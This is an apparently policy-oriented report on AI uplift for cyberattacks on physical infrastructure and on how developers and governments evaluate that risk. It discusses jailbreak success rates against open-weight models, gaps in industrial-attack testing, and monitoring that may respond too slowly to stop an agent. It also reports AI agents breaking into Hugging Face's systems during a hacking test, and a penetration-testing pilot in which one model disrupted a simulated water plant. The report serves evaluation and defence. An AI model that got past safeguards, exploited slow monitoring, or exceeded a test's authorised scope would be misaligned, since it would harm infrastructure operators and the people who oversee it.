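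A novice would benefit mainly from an agent's ability to solve the connection problem in minutes. A skilled person would save some hours and could do what the model could not, as an Anthropic researcher with more robotics experience did by programming the robot to fetch the ball. A state team whose engineers already know the equipment would gain much less. All three would find a real target harder than a robot whose owner is trying to make it work.

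### Experts who want to work faster

AI can also help people who are already skilled. SecurityBrief US's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a three-day hacking contest in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Elite teams with AI completed challenges about four times as fast as elite teams without it. Lower-ranked teams with AI were 12.5% slower than comparable teams without it, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops.

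The contest is weak evidence that AI slows beginners down, though it seems to contradict RAND's finding that novices may gain most. Teams chose whether to use agents, and the organiser, Hack The Box, compared them by rank. If AI lifted a beginner team into the middle of the table, that team no longer counted as lower-ranked, so the teams left at the bottom with AI were the ones it had failed to help. The elite teams' speed may also partly reflect which teams chose to use agents, but it fits other evidence that experts work faster with AI.

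Some of that evidence comes from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), which runs a model water treatment plant for CISA. In summer 2025 its experts used Claude to rebuild an attack on the plant, so that defenders could test whether their protections would stop it. The attack had more than 100 steps. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports the laboratory's estimate that rebuilding it took three hours instead of several weeks.

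According to PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026), rebuilding a sophisticated attack by hand can cost tens of thousands of dollars, because programmers have to sort through hundreds of tools and fix new errors each time they run the attack. The laboratory's agent works from a plain-English description and fixes its own errors. In one run, a tool the researchers had prepared failed, and Claude switched to another known method without being told to.

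The three hours don't include building the agent and its tools, and nobody timed a team doing the same job by hand. The published result also covers only the time taken, not what happened to the water. Even so, the time saving is probably real and large, and the model used, Claude Sonnet 4, is now old.

This exercise is weak evidence about novices, because experts supplied the attack description, the tools and the plant. A skilled team with its own test equipment could use the same approach to test a plan, revise it and test it again in one afternoon. State teams fit this description best, because they have both the expertise and somewhere to practise.

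### What state teams lack

State teams already have much of what AI gives a novice, but they still need time to learn each kind of equipment, and AI can now shorten that work. A security specialist quoted in Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) says attackers used to have to get hold of a device, or study its manuals at length, before they could target it.

The largest attacks may depend more on organisation than on any one skill. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, estimates that causing $100 billion in damage would take a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week, about 10,000 times the disruption of any grid cyberattack so far. That ratio looks about right. The Ukrainian blackout of 2015 caused at most 56,000 customer-days of lost power (225,000 customers for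 a quarter of a day), and the hypothetical one would cause 700 million person-days.

GovAI found no single technical bottleneck in such an attack. The main constraint seems to be coordinating many kinds of work against dozens or hundreds of targets, so a saving like PNNL's could matter to a state. Preparing attacks on 100 sites would take one expert about four years at two weeks per site, but less than eight weeks at three hours per site. The real saving would be smaller because rebuilding an attack from a description is easier than designing one. The attackers would also still have to get into all 100 sites and stay hidden.

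Murray and colleagues' formula for volume uplift is a better measure for state teams than the change in success at a single site. A state team might have succeeded at any one of the 100 sites without AI, so the uplift at that site could be close to zero even if AI made the whole campaign possible.

### Refusals and downloadable models

Models refused requests from half of the RAND participants with AI access. Of those participants, 40% needed three or more follow-up requests, so refusals seriously slowed about one in five people with AI access. The trial therefore measured what people could do with the public products, and the same models without safeguards might have helped more. In the re-test, the agents needed only straightforward instructions to solve every challenge, so refusals can't have been much of an obstacle there.

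Developers of closed models can also monitor users, ban accounts and limit their strongest models to selected organisations. Developers can't do this with open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run privately. AISI points out that releasing a model this way is permanent, because nobody can recall the copies. How soon open-weight models match today's best closed ones therefore matters for which attackers gain most.

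Open-weight models were most recently about half a year behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matches the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, date the result to October, which would put GLM-5.3 at about the level of the best closed models in late March or April, when Mythos Preview appeared. AISI had measured a gap of 4 to 7 months in July. The two organisations used different tests, so Epoch AI's higher figure doesn't show that the gap has grown.

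Anthropic's researchers think cyber capabilities at the level of Mythos Preview have now spread. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 is also strong at building complete exploits without human help. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, so it gains if customers believe these findings. But CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, had already found with AISI that the safeguards of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, didn't stop it from attempting attacks. Kimi K3 also completed an attack on AISI's simulated office network in one of ten attempts.

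Other results for GLM-5.3 are more modest. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once in tests by the company Irregular. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but it was behind the leading models.

The lag also depends on what companies release. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model before publishing the weights. This might protect against misuse for longer than training a model to refuse, since AISI says people with the weights can often undo refusal training easily.

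All these measurements concern ordinary software and office networks. On *PLCBench*'s real controllers, GPT-5.5 succeeded far more often than the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the gap there looked much wider last summer. Nobody has published a result for GLM-5.3 on controllers. If GLM-5.3 has caught up, careful attackers may benefit most. A novice might use whatever model is easiest to sign up for, but a state team or an experienced gang has good reason not to leave a record of its plans on an American company's servers.

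### Motive and deterrence

Skill is probably not the only thing limiting physical attacks, since several states seem able to cause much more damage than they have. *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure against Evolving Cyber Threats*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes how the China-linked group Volt Typhoon spent nearly a year in the control network of a small Massachusetts utility. The group was collecting information about operating procedures and the layout of the grid rather than trying to cause an immediate blackout.

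Blavatnik School of Government's *The Digital Security Equilibrium* argues that highly destructive attacks are rare because they are difficult and expensive, and because the few states that can carry them out think about the consequences. It cites a US assessment that China could attack American infrastructure but is unlikely to do so outside a serious confrontation, most likely over Taiwan. GovAI thinks the strongest states are also held back by fear of retaliation or escalation, so it is unclear whether making grid attacks easier for them would raise the risk much. In Murray and colleagues' model of a state attack on a large utility, the attackers deliberately limit the damage, aiming to cause billions of dollars in losses without making retaliation certain.

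Volt Typhoon's behaviour doesn't prove restraint, though, because a group still preparing would behave the same way. Deterrence also didn't stop Iranian-affiliated hackers from disrupting American controllers in 2026, when Iran and the United States were already in conflict, and it works poorly when the victim can't tell who attacked. Sperisen and colleagues warn that agents building on other attackers' break-ins could make attackers even harder to identify.

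The opposing view is that many people want to wreck industrial plants but few know how. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues this from a review of roughly forty incidents by the security company Kaspersky. In one of them, an intruder who understood refrigeration destroyed the compressors at an Israeli food producer, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. The company that handled the response blamed a group directed by the Iranian state. The makers of ZionSiphon, the faulty malware aimed at Israeli desalination plants, seem to have been just as hostile but achieved nothing. According to the article, AI is starting to supply the missing knowledge. Its example is Monterrey, where Claude recognised an industrial gateway for an attacker with no apparent OT knowledge.

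Both views can be right, because they describe different attackers. The expected number of successful attacks in a year is

successful attacks = attempts × P(success per attempt)

Deterrence reduces the number of attempts, and lack of skill makes each attempt less likely to succeed. The invented numbers below show how AI could affect a deterred group and an undeterred one.

| | State teams in peacetime | Hostile amateurs |
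|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| Chance of success without AI | 50% | 0.001% |
| Chance of success with AI | 60% | 0.1% |
| Successful attacks per year without AI | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Successful attacks per year with AI | 0.06 | 1 |

The state teams' uplift is 10 percentage points and the amateurs' is only about 0.1, yet nearly all the additional attacks come from the amateurs. The effect of a given uplift depends on how motivated the attackers are. In a war, the state teams could make a hundred times as many attempts, which would result in six successful attacks a year with AI and five without it.

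Nobody knows how many hostile amateurs there are. The Blavatnik School essay identifies terrorist groups as the main concern. They have long wanted powerful cyber capabilities but failed to acquire them, and they are unlikely to be as cautious as governments. If a lack of skill has stopped them, deterrence won't stop them once AI supplies it. GovAI adds that before AI could help such people cause $100 billion in damage to the grid, it would probably make them more dangerous in other ways. GovAI considers attacks causing $10 billion in damage noticeably easier, and suggests that this amount may be a more useful threshold for requiring extra precautions.

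Criminals are in between. They can be skilled and are often hard to arrest, but they usually want money, and destroying a turbine earns them nothing. For most gangs, AI will probably make extortion through office computers more profitable before it gives them any reason to attack physical equipment.

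## What developers and governments test now

Companies that build frontier models publish frameworks describing which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without extra protection. Some of these frameworks cover attacks on infrastructure, but published tests of such attacks are much harder to find. Most tests measure how well a model breaks into browsers, operating systems and office networks, so developers have to judge what the results mean for a power station or a waterworks.

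### Cyber thresholds

Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the thresholds of six member companies as they stood in January. The table paraphrases these thresholds and omits the lower levels and the highest level of Microsoft's scale.

| Developer | What triggers the threshold | Infrastructure or physical harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Not named |
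| OpenAI, "Critical" | Without human help, the model finds unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened "critical systems" and builds working exploits; or it devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal | "Critical systems", with no definition in the trigger |
| Anthropic | The model greatly enhances or automates sophisticated destructive attacks | "Destructive" attacks, with no target named |
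| Google DeepMind | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Not named |
| Microsoft, "High" | The model gives meaningful uplift to low- or medium-skilled people attempting highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Critical infrastructure named |
| Meta | The model automates a break-in to a well-protected corporate network, automates attacks on unknown flaws in popular software, or enables economically damaging scams | Not named |
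| Amazon | The model helps a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate their use | Not named |

Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's triggers are broad enough to include a blackout or a poisoned water supply. But they don't require tests for either, so a developer could conclude a model is below the threshold after testing it only on ordinary software. Meta's conditions are more specific, and a model could be very good at attacking water plants without meeting any of them.

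When a model meets a threshold, the developer generally has to assess it further, add safeguards, or restrict its development or release. The Frontier Model Forum notes that companies still have to decide what counts as "significant" or "meaningful" help. It also finds that the frameworks focus on people with little skill and generally cover state teams only slightly. Microsoft's highest level is an exception because it covers well-resourced experts attacking hardened targets. The limited coverage of state teams matters for physical attacks because those teams are the best equipped to carry them out.

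### How OpenAI handled Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the first model the company rated Critical for cybersecurity. The events before its release show what such a rating can change.

OpenAI was already tightening its security that summer. During a hacking test, some of its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not one of them, but OpenAI paused some of its frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks.

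On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Acting on this preliminary judgement, OpenAI stopped internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

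OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), from 18 August, estimates that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold then, but it restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. The model came out two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning, with its strongest cyber abilities reserved for a small group of testers.

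OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the evidence for the rating. In the most demanding tests, experts watched Astra attack widely used, hardened software but gave it no ideas. Astra found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the browser's normal protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Astra also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

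Outside testing supported the finding that Astra was much more capable than its predecessor. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra had no success against fully hardened targets, and its score for avoiding detection barely rose, from 51% to 52%. The claim that Astra could break into hardened systems therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's own tests. But Irregular may define "fully hardened" more strictly than OpenAI defines "hardened", and OpenAI had a clear commercial reason not to delay its product without good cause.

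The main evidence on the trigger's "critical systems" came from a browser and an operating system, not from power stations. An attacker who can break into such software could get through many office networks on the way to a plant. The tests didn't measure what Astra could do after reaching the plant's controllers.

### Industrial attacks in the Astra system card

OpenAI considered industrial attacks when it designed Astra's safeguards. The system card lists three catastrophic scenarios: a self-spreading attack on a widely used system, disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and a major intrusion into the international financial system. For each, OpenAI assesses whether Astra reduces the skill, time, cost or effort needed to find flaws, build exploits, link the steps of an attack and sustain an intrusion.

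These four tasks mostly match the second and third attack stages. Sustaining an intrusion means staying inside a network, which is different from keeping a tank or turbine in a dangerous state. The list leaves out the work that the attackers behind Triton failed at.

The card's section on cyber capabilities describes no test on an industrial controller or a vehicle. The closest is a benchmark of 262 compiled programs, some of them firmware, that models must understand without the source code. Astra fully solved 99.2% of them in at least one of four attempts, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. So Astra would probably find the firmware in Forescout's experiment easier to read than the older Claude models did. But the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can work without feedback from a physical device, and lacking that feedback also held those models back.

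The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to consider linking each scenario they fear to the tests that measure it. OpenAI's list of scenarios includes industrial disruption, but the published tests measure only some of the skills it would require. The Forum's own list of warning signs has a similar gap, because none of the signs requires knowing how a physical process behaves. They are planning attacks, finding unknown flaws, writing complex malware, gaining greater access within a system, and attacking hardened targets without human help.

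Google DeepMind's 2025 framework offers a way to choose better tests by concentrating on the steps that have taken attackers the most effort. For an office network, that may be finding an unknown flaw, while for a plant it may be understanding the industrial process or finding somewhere to practise. The same method should therefore lead testers to different tests for each.

In one of its biology tests, OpenAI has models look for mistakes in 52 laboratory procedures that scientists had used themselves. The test is meant to measure practical knowledge that isn't available online, and twelve PhD-level experts also took it. The cyber section of OpenAI's system card has no equivalent test based on the experience of control engineers.

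#### Whether a separate industrial test would matter

A bad result on an industrial test would probably have changed little for Astra, which already had OpenAI's strictest cyber safeguards, but it could matter more for models with lower ratings. GPT-5.5 succeeded in most of its *PLCBench* runs even though it was below the Critical level. This was possible because the Critical threshold measures the ability to break into hardened software, which the benchmark didn't require.

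OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are rated High for cyber capability and have the safeguards that the company designed for the GPT-5.6 models. That rating doesn't indicate whether either model is as good as GPT-5.5 at controlling industrial processes. If one is, those safeguards may be the main obstacle for someone using it to attack a plant with open controllers.

The safeguard tests also depend heavily on ordinary software. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber requests designed to trick it into helping, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but this figure isn't broken down by type of target. When outside testers find a trick that works, OpenAI checks how much forbidden help it unlocks, then uses browser exploits to test whether the model keeps its hacking skill. A tricked model might do badly on the browser exploits and still be able to operate a pump.

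Monitoring may also be too slow to protect physical targets. For internal training and testing, OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. In the most serious cases, staff are expected to stop the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A typical *PLCBench* run could be over before anyone intervened. The monitors for Astra's public version can pause some tasks automatically, and separate filters can block harmful answers, but OpenAI acknowledges that an agent can do harm before the monitors stop it. Interrupting an agent while it is stealing files limits the loss, but a valve it has already opened may stay open.

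### Unpublished tests

OpenAI could have run an industrial test without publishing it. The company describes the safeguards part of the card as a public summary of an internal report, which contains further details that could help attackers. It also said in August that it would work with government agencies and AI safety organisations to test Astra, and any of them could have tried the model on real controllers without announcing it.

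There is some reason to doubt that OpenAI had a major industrial result of its own. It reported how long Astra took to break into a browser and an operating system without naming the products or describing the methods, and it could have reported an attack on a controller the same way. This is weak evidence, because naming even the type of equipment might reveal more when few manufacturers make it, and a company may prefer not to publish a result that alarms its customers.

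Developers can publish the results of industrial tests without revealing an attack method, as Anthropic did when it included the UK institute's findings in the system card for Claude Mythos 5. But the institute is a government laboratory and doesn't always get to test new models before launch.

It would also help to know whether a worrying result could change a model's rating. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests that inform its Critical cyber rating from "additional informational assessments". If a developer put an industrial test in the second group, it might publish a worrying score without adding any safeguards in response.

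OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities in three areas, and attacks on physical systems fall under cybersecurity. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the highest thresholds. A new version could treat industrial attacks separately, but the plans OpenAI announced that month concerned monitoring, security and alignment (getting models to behave as intended).

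### Government tests

Government laboratories can test models from several companies in the same way, including Chinese models whose developers have signed no agreement with them. The laboratories may have little time to test a model before anyone can download it. Moonshot, for example, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published the first results of their joint assessment on 23 July.

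They ran only some of their cyber tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model. Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of building browser exploits, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but it never ran code of its choosing on the target. The most capable models did so in 20 of 41 cases on average. On AISI's simulated office network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5.

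The assessment reports no industrial test, although AISI has an industrial range. At a well-defended plant, an attacker would probably need to get past the office network first, so the choice of tests is understandable when time is short. But plants with exposed controllers don't have that protection. Testers can return to a downloadable model later, and university researchers can test it without the developer's permission, but by then nobody can withdraw it.

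AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, also simulates an office network, despite its name. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range's designers reviewed the network's security and deliberately left no route through it. This removes one of the main advantages AISI's older ranges gave an attacker.

GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Even with only 12 attempts, the true success rate under the test conditions is probably above 70%. But those conditions favoured the model, because AISI had switched off its cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a mistake in the set-up gave it a head start.

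The result makes it harder to rely on an office network to protect a plant. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now. If reaching the control network is becoming easy for the best models, how much physical harm they could do will depend largely on the later attack stages, which have the fewest public tests.

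### Access for defenders

Safeguards that stop attackers can also stop a plant's own security staff, since both may ask how to break into the same equipment. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore given selected defenders access to abilities they withhold from the public.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access. Daybreak Blue offers general models with fewer restrictions on defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for cybersecurity. Applicants have to prove their identity and accept monitoring, among other conditions.

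With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a working demonstration of a flaw, and with Daybreak Blue it completed 92%. Defenders use such demonstrations to find out which flaws are dangerous enough to fix first. Astra may refuse or interrupt legitimate work by defenders who don't have Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may even stop tasks unrelated to security.

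An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that some of the first people to get Astra's full cyber abilities were responsible for protecting critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the organisations, so it isn't clear whether any of them run pumps or turbines.

Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to a much smaller group. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* counts 11 organisations with access, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Nozomi Networks' *AI Just Changed Vulnerability Discovery Forever* puts the early size of the same programme, Project Glasswing, at about 50 and reports that it was growing to about 200 partners in more than 15 countries.

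Nozomi Networks, which sells security for industrial systems, complained that the programme appeared to include no organisations that specialise in protecting such systems. It argued that finding flaws in industrial equipment often requires the physical device, and that judging how much a flaw matters requires knowing what the device does in a particular plant. Nozomi would benefit from joining the programme and offered to do so in the same post, but Forescout's experience with a real controller supports its point about needing the physical device.

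The expansion partly addresses the complaint, because the new partners reportedly include organisations in power, water and healthcare. Utilities know their own processes well, but they can't fully replace equipment manufacturers or specialist security companies in such a programme. A manufacturer can rewrite the firmware of its controllers, which a utility can't do, and security companies see the same equipment at many plants.

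Security companies are also the most practical way to reach small utilities, many of which have no security staff to apply for special access. OpenAI lets companies including Accenture, IBM, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks build its models into products and services for their customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*. These are mostly general technology companies, though Palo Alto Networks' research arm produced the study of the Iranian campaign against water controllers.

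Better access won't remove the delay in repairing plants. Until an owner can install a fix, the most useful help may be advice on which controllers to disconnect from the internet and which dangerous commands to block.

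## How to design tests for targets with physical consequences

A developer that wants to know whether its model could help someone damage a waterworks first has to decide what to test it on, with options ranging from a list of questions to a working plant.

### Test environments

| Environment | Realism | Cost per run | Repeatability | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Tests knowledge; nothing reacts to the answers | Very low | Almost perfect | Almost none |
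| Software simulation | The process reacts, but only as its designers modelled it | About $1 to $85 in model fees | High; many copies can run at once | None to equipment, if isolated |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Real controllers, simulated process | Model fees plus laboratory time | Good, if testers check every reset | Can ruin a controller |
| Full physical plant | Real controllers, pumps and water | Highest | Poor; parts wear and conditions drift | Injury or serious damage |

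*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes a useful rule for interpreting such tests: a claim about the real world can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it needs. Suppose an agent takes over a real controller and makes a crudely simulated tank overflow. This is strong evidence that the agent can operate the controller, but weak evidence that it could flood a real plant, because that claim also depends on how accurately the tank was simulated.

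The simulation costs in the table come from AISI's long attack ranges. A full run with DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $1.19, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, excluding the cost of building the range. With real controllers, time is a larger constraint than fees. The 240 runs in *PLCBench* took 118 controller-hours, and each controller could handle only one run at a time, so the tests need about 30 hours of laboratory time even with all four controllers working in parallel.

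Low cost matters because it lets researchers run each test many times, and they learn little from a small sample. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviewed 19 papers on AI hacking and found that researchers typically ran each test between one and six times per model. A model that fails all five of its attempts could still have a true success rate of 45%.

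Simulations also allow tests that nobody should run on real equipment. *CoFacS* (2025), which simulates a complete factory, points out that owners can't test new security measures on live production systems, and that some scenarios are too dangerous even for a physical test plant.

But a simulation can make an attack look easier than it is. Agents in *PLCBench* did better on a software controller than on the real ones, though only because two of the real ones were hard to communicate with. This suggests using a software controller for most of the runs that study the physical process, and real controllers to measure how often an agent reaches that process.

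Hardware-in-the-loop tests can use more complex systems than simple tanks. *iFAN Ecosystem* (2026) describes a set-up that connects industrial controllers to a training-grade simulator of a full nuclear plant. The controllers take over selected functions, such as controlling the water level in a steam generator, while the simulator runs the rest of the plant. A test like this costs more to build than one with a simple tank, but it can show how a disturbance in one part of a plant affects the others.

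A full plant is most useful at the end of testing, for checking a few results that depend on real pumps, valves and sensors. It is better to find out earlier whether a model can connect to the controller.

### What omissions do to the estimate

Most public tests leave out something that matters in a real attack. The table shows which way each omission usually pushes the estimate.

| Left out | Usual effect on the estimate | Main exception |
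|---|---|---|
| Independent physical measurement | Too high | Harm the agent caused without noticing |
| Credit by stage | Too low for the stages the agent completed | – |
| Matched group without AI | Too high | – |
| Strong elicitation | Too low | Attackers with little money or patience |
| Working safety systems | Too high | Attackers who only want a shutdown |
| Human operators | Too high | Operators who make a mistake worse |
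| Active defenders | Too high | Plants where nobody is watching |

#### Physical measurement and partial credit

An agent may report success because a controller accepted its command. In *PLCBench*, counting accepted commands as successes would have given a success rate of 59% instead of 31%. *PLCBench* avoided this error by recording the agent's actions, the network traffic and the state of the process out of the agent's reach. It scored these records with fixed rules rather than a human or AI judge, so scoring the same records again gives the same result.

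Tests on a full plant should measure physical effects with separate sensors that aren't connected to the control network. Stuxnet showed operators normal readings while it broke centrifuges, and a test that relied on the plant's own screens could miss a similar attack. Separate sensors would also record damage that the agent neither intended nor noticed.

A single pass-or-fail score doesn't show how far the agent got. All the studies that Happe and Cito reviewed reported such scores, but only 6 of the 18 systems they covered tracked intermediate steps. Without this tracking, AISI could not have seen that the April failures on its industrial range happened in the office part.

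Partial credit can introduce errors. Happe and Cito note that a test which looks for particular commands may give no credit to a newer model that uses a newer tool. Another benchmark has an optional mode that asks the agent a question at each step, which guides it towards the solution. Defining the later stages by physical conditions, as *PLCBench* did with its markers, avoids both problems, because evaluators can detect an overfilled tank whichever tool the agent used and without asking it questions.

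Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a scoring system that rates how hard each step in a hacking scenario would be for a human. Irregular publishes the profile of steps alongside the total score because two scenarios with the same total can require very different skills. The system leaves out steps that require being near the target, since AI systems can't currently do them. A test for vehicles or plants would have to include those steps and record whether a person did them.

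Testers can also give the agent access to the controller at the start of a few runs, so that its failures in the office network don't hide what it could do to the process. The overall estimate should still come from runs that start with the first stage of the attack, because success at one stage may depend on what the agent learned in the previous one.

#### A matched group without AI

Measuring uplift without an unaided group assumes that the unaided success rate is zero, which overstates uplift by the actual unaided rate. If unaided technicians could do the *PLCBench* job 30% of the time, GPT-5.5's uplift would be 49 percentage points instead of 79.

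The comparison is fair only if both groups have the same target, equipment and time limit, and participants are randomly assigned to the groups. A third group that can ask a chatbot for advice but can't hand the work to an agent would let testers separate the effect of assistance from that of autonomy, which RAND's two studies couldn't do.

The number of participants a trial needs depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 5% to 15%, a trial needs about 160 people in each group. To detect a rise from 5% to 55%, it needs about 16 in each group. If agents now help novices as much as the laboratory results suggest, a fairly small trial could show it. If a small trial found no effect, there could still be a modest uplift that mattered across thousands of attempts.

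#### Strong elicitation

Testers who give a model too little time, money or software will underestimate it. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found gains of up to 59% on AISI's office and industrial ranges when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. Purpose-built tools also mattered a lot in the substation tests.

Giving models additional software can also change which ones look dangerous. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th of 18 models when tested alone, but pairing it with attack software undermined the ranking. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk". Booz Allen sells security services, but its conclusion fits the other evidence.

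Not every attacker will work as hard as a good testing team, so the most useful report gives success rates at several levels of effort. It should also give separate results with the developer's safeguards on and off.

Testers go too far if they adjust their tools to the exact plant on which they score the model, because the score would then overstate how well the model does on an unfamiliar plant. They should develop the tools on one simulated plant and score the model on another.

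#### Safety systems and operators

Tests like *PLCBench* that have no separate safety system usually exaggerate the danger. A realistic test should include one, configured as engineers would configure it for the process being tested.

A safe shutdown, like the two in the Triton attack, protects workers but also causes an outage, which may be the attacker's goal. Testers should therefore score injury, equipment damage and loss of service separately, because a safety system can prevent the first two by causing the third.

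Safety responses can also create new openings for an attacker. *Safety Graph* (2026) studies this problem on a simulated chemical plant with a controller, an operator's screen and a firewall between the office and control networks. A test that ended when the safety response began would miss any weakness the response created.

Operators usually reduce the harm from an attack, as they did in Minnesota and Poland, so a test without them makes attacks look more effective. They can also misread a situation, as the owner of the smaller Polish heat plant did at first. Only people who run such plants can show how often operators reduce the harm and how often they misread the situation, and they should do their normal work during the test.

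The operators have to agree to take part, but they shouldn't know whether or when an attack will come during their shift. People waiting for an attack are likely to notice it sooner than they normally would. Some shifts should have no attack, so that testers can count false alarms. The most useful measurements are how long operators take to notice a problem and how long they then take to make the process safe.

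#### Active defenders

Happe and Cito found no benchmark in which attackers faced active defenders. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of defenders by using AI agents for both attack and defense. The attacking agent achieved between 41% and 100% of its goals without defenders, depending on the scenario, and between 0% and 55% with them.

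The matched comparisons are more informative than these ranges. On two networks, one with 6 machines and one with 30, the attacker's score fell from 100% to zero against the most effective defence. In a military scenario, the attacker went from taking over all 16 machines to none. The defender had less effect in a company network, where it slowed the attacker to a third of its former speed and cut the number of compromised machines by 45%.

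Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops one of the defending models they tested, and others work for a company that sells cyber ranges. They tested office-style networks, where a defender can change settings on every machine within minutes. Plant owners often can't do that without stopping production, so AI defenders might achieve less in plants.

Automated defenders might also do damage. In the company scenario, a smaller defending model detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger one but locked itself out, and the attacker still took over 11 of 13 machines. In a control room, a defender that locked out the operators would have caused the disruption an attacker wants. Tests with automated defenders should therefore count the disruption the defenders cause.

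Including defenders also keeps a test useful for longer. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A range that goes from never solved to always solved in one generation of models can't show how much the next generation improves. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that AI defenders would improve along with the attackers and keep the test difficult. Testers would still need to keep one version of the defender unchanged to tell whether a lower score meant a weaker attacker or a stronger defence.

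Testers should also run the test without defenders, since many small utilities have no security staff. Owners could then compare the two results to see how much a monitoring team might help.

These errors don't reliably cancel out. Some rules in *PLCBench* made success easier and others made it harder, and the results don't show which effect was larger. Testers who can't include everything should at least state whether each omission is likely to raise or lower the estimate.

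### The Stanford pilot

Attack tests usually measure whether an agent reached its goal. *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a small 2026 pilot by Ho at Stanford University, also measured what the agent disrupted along the way. A penetration test is an authorised attack that looks for flaws so that the owner can fix them. Four models each had 30 minutes to test a business website and 30 minutes to test a simulated water treatment plant, with rules about what they were allowed to do.

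An automatic check ran every 20 seconds to test whether the plant still worked and whether its chemicals were within safe limits. The availability score was the share of checks the plant passed.

| Model on the water plant | Flaws found | Availability | Unsafe changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 8 of 10 | 17% | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 2 of 10 | 100% | 0 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 1 of 10 | 100% | 0 |
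| Qwen3 235B | 1 of 10 | 100% | 0 |

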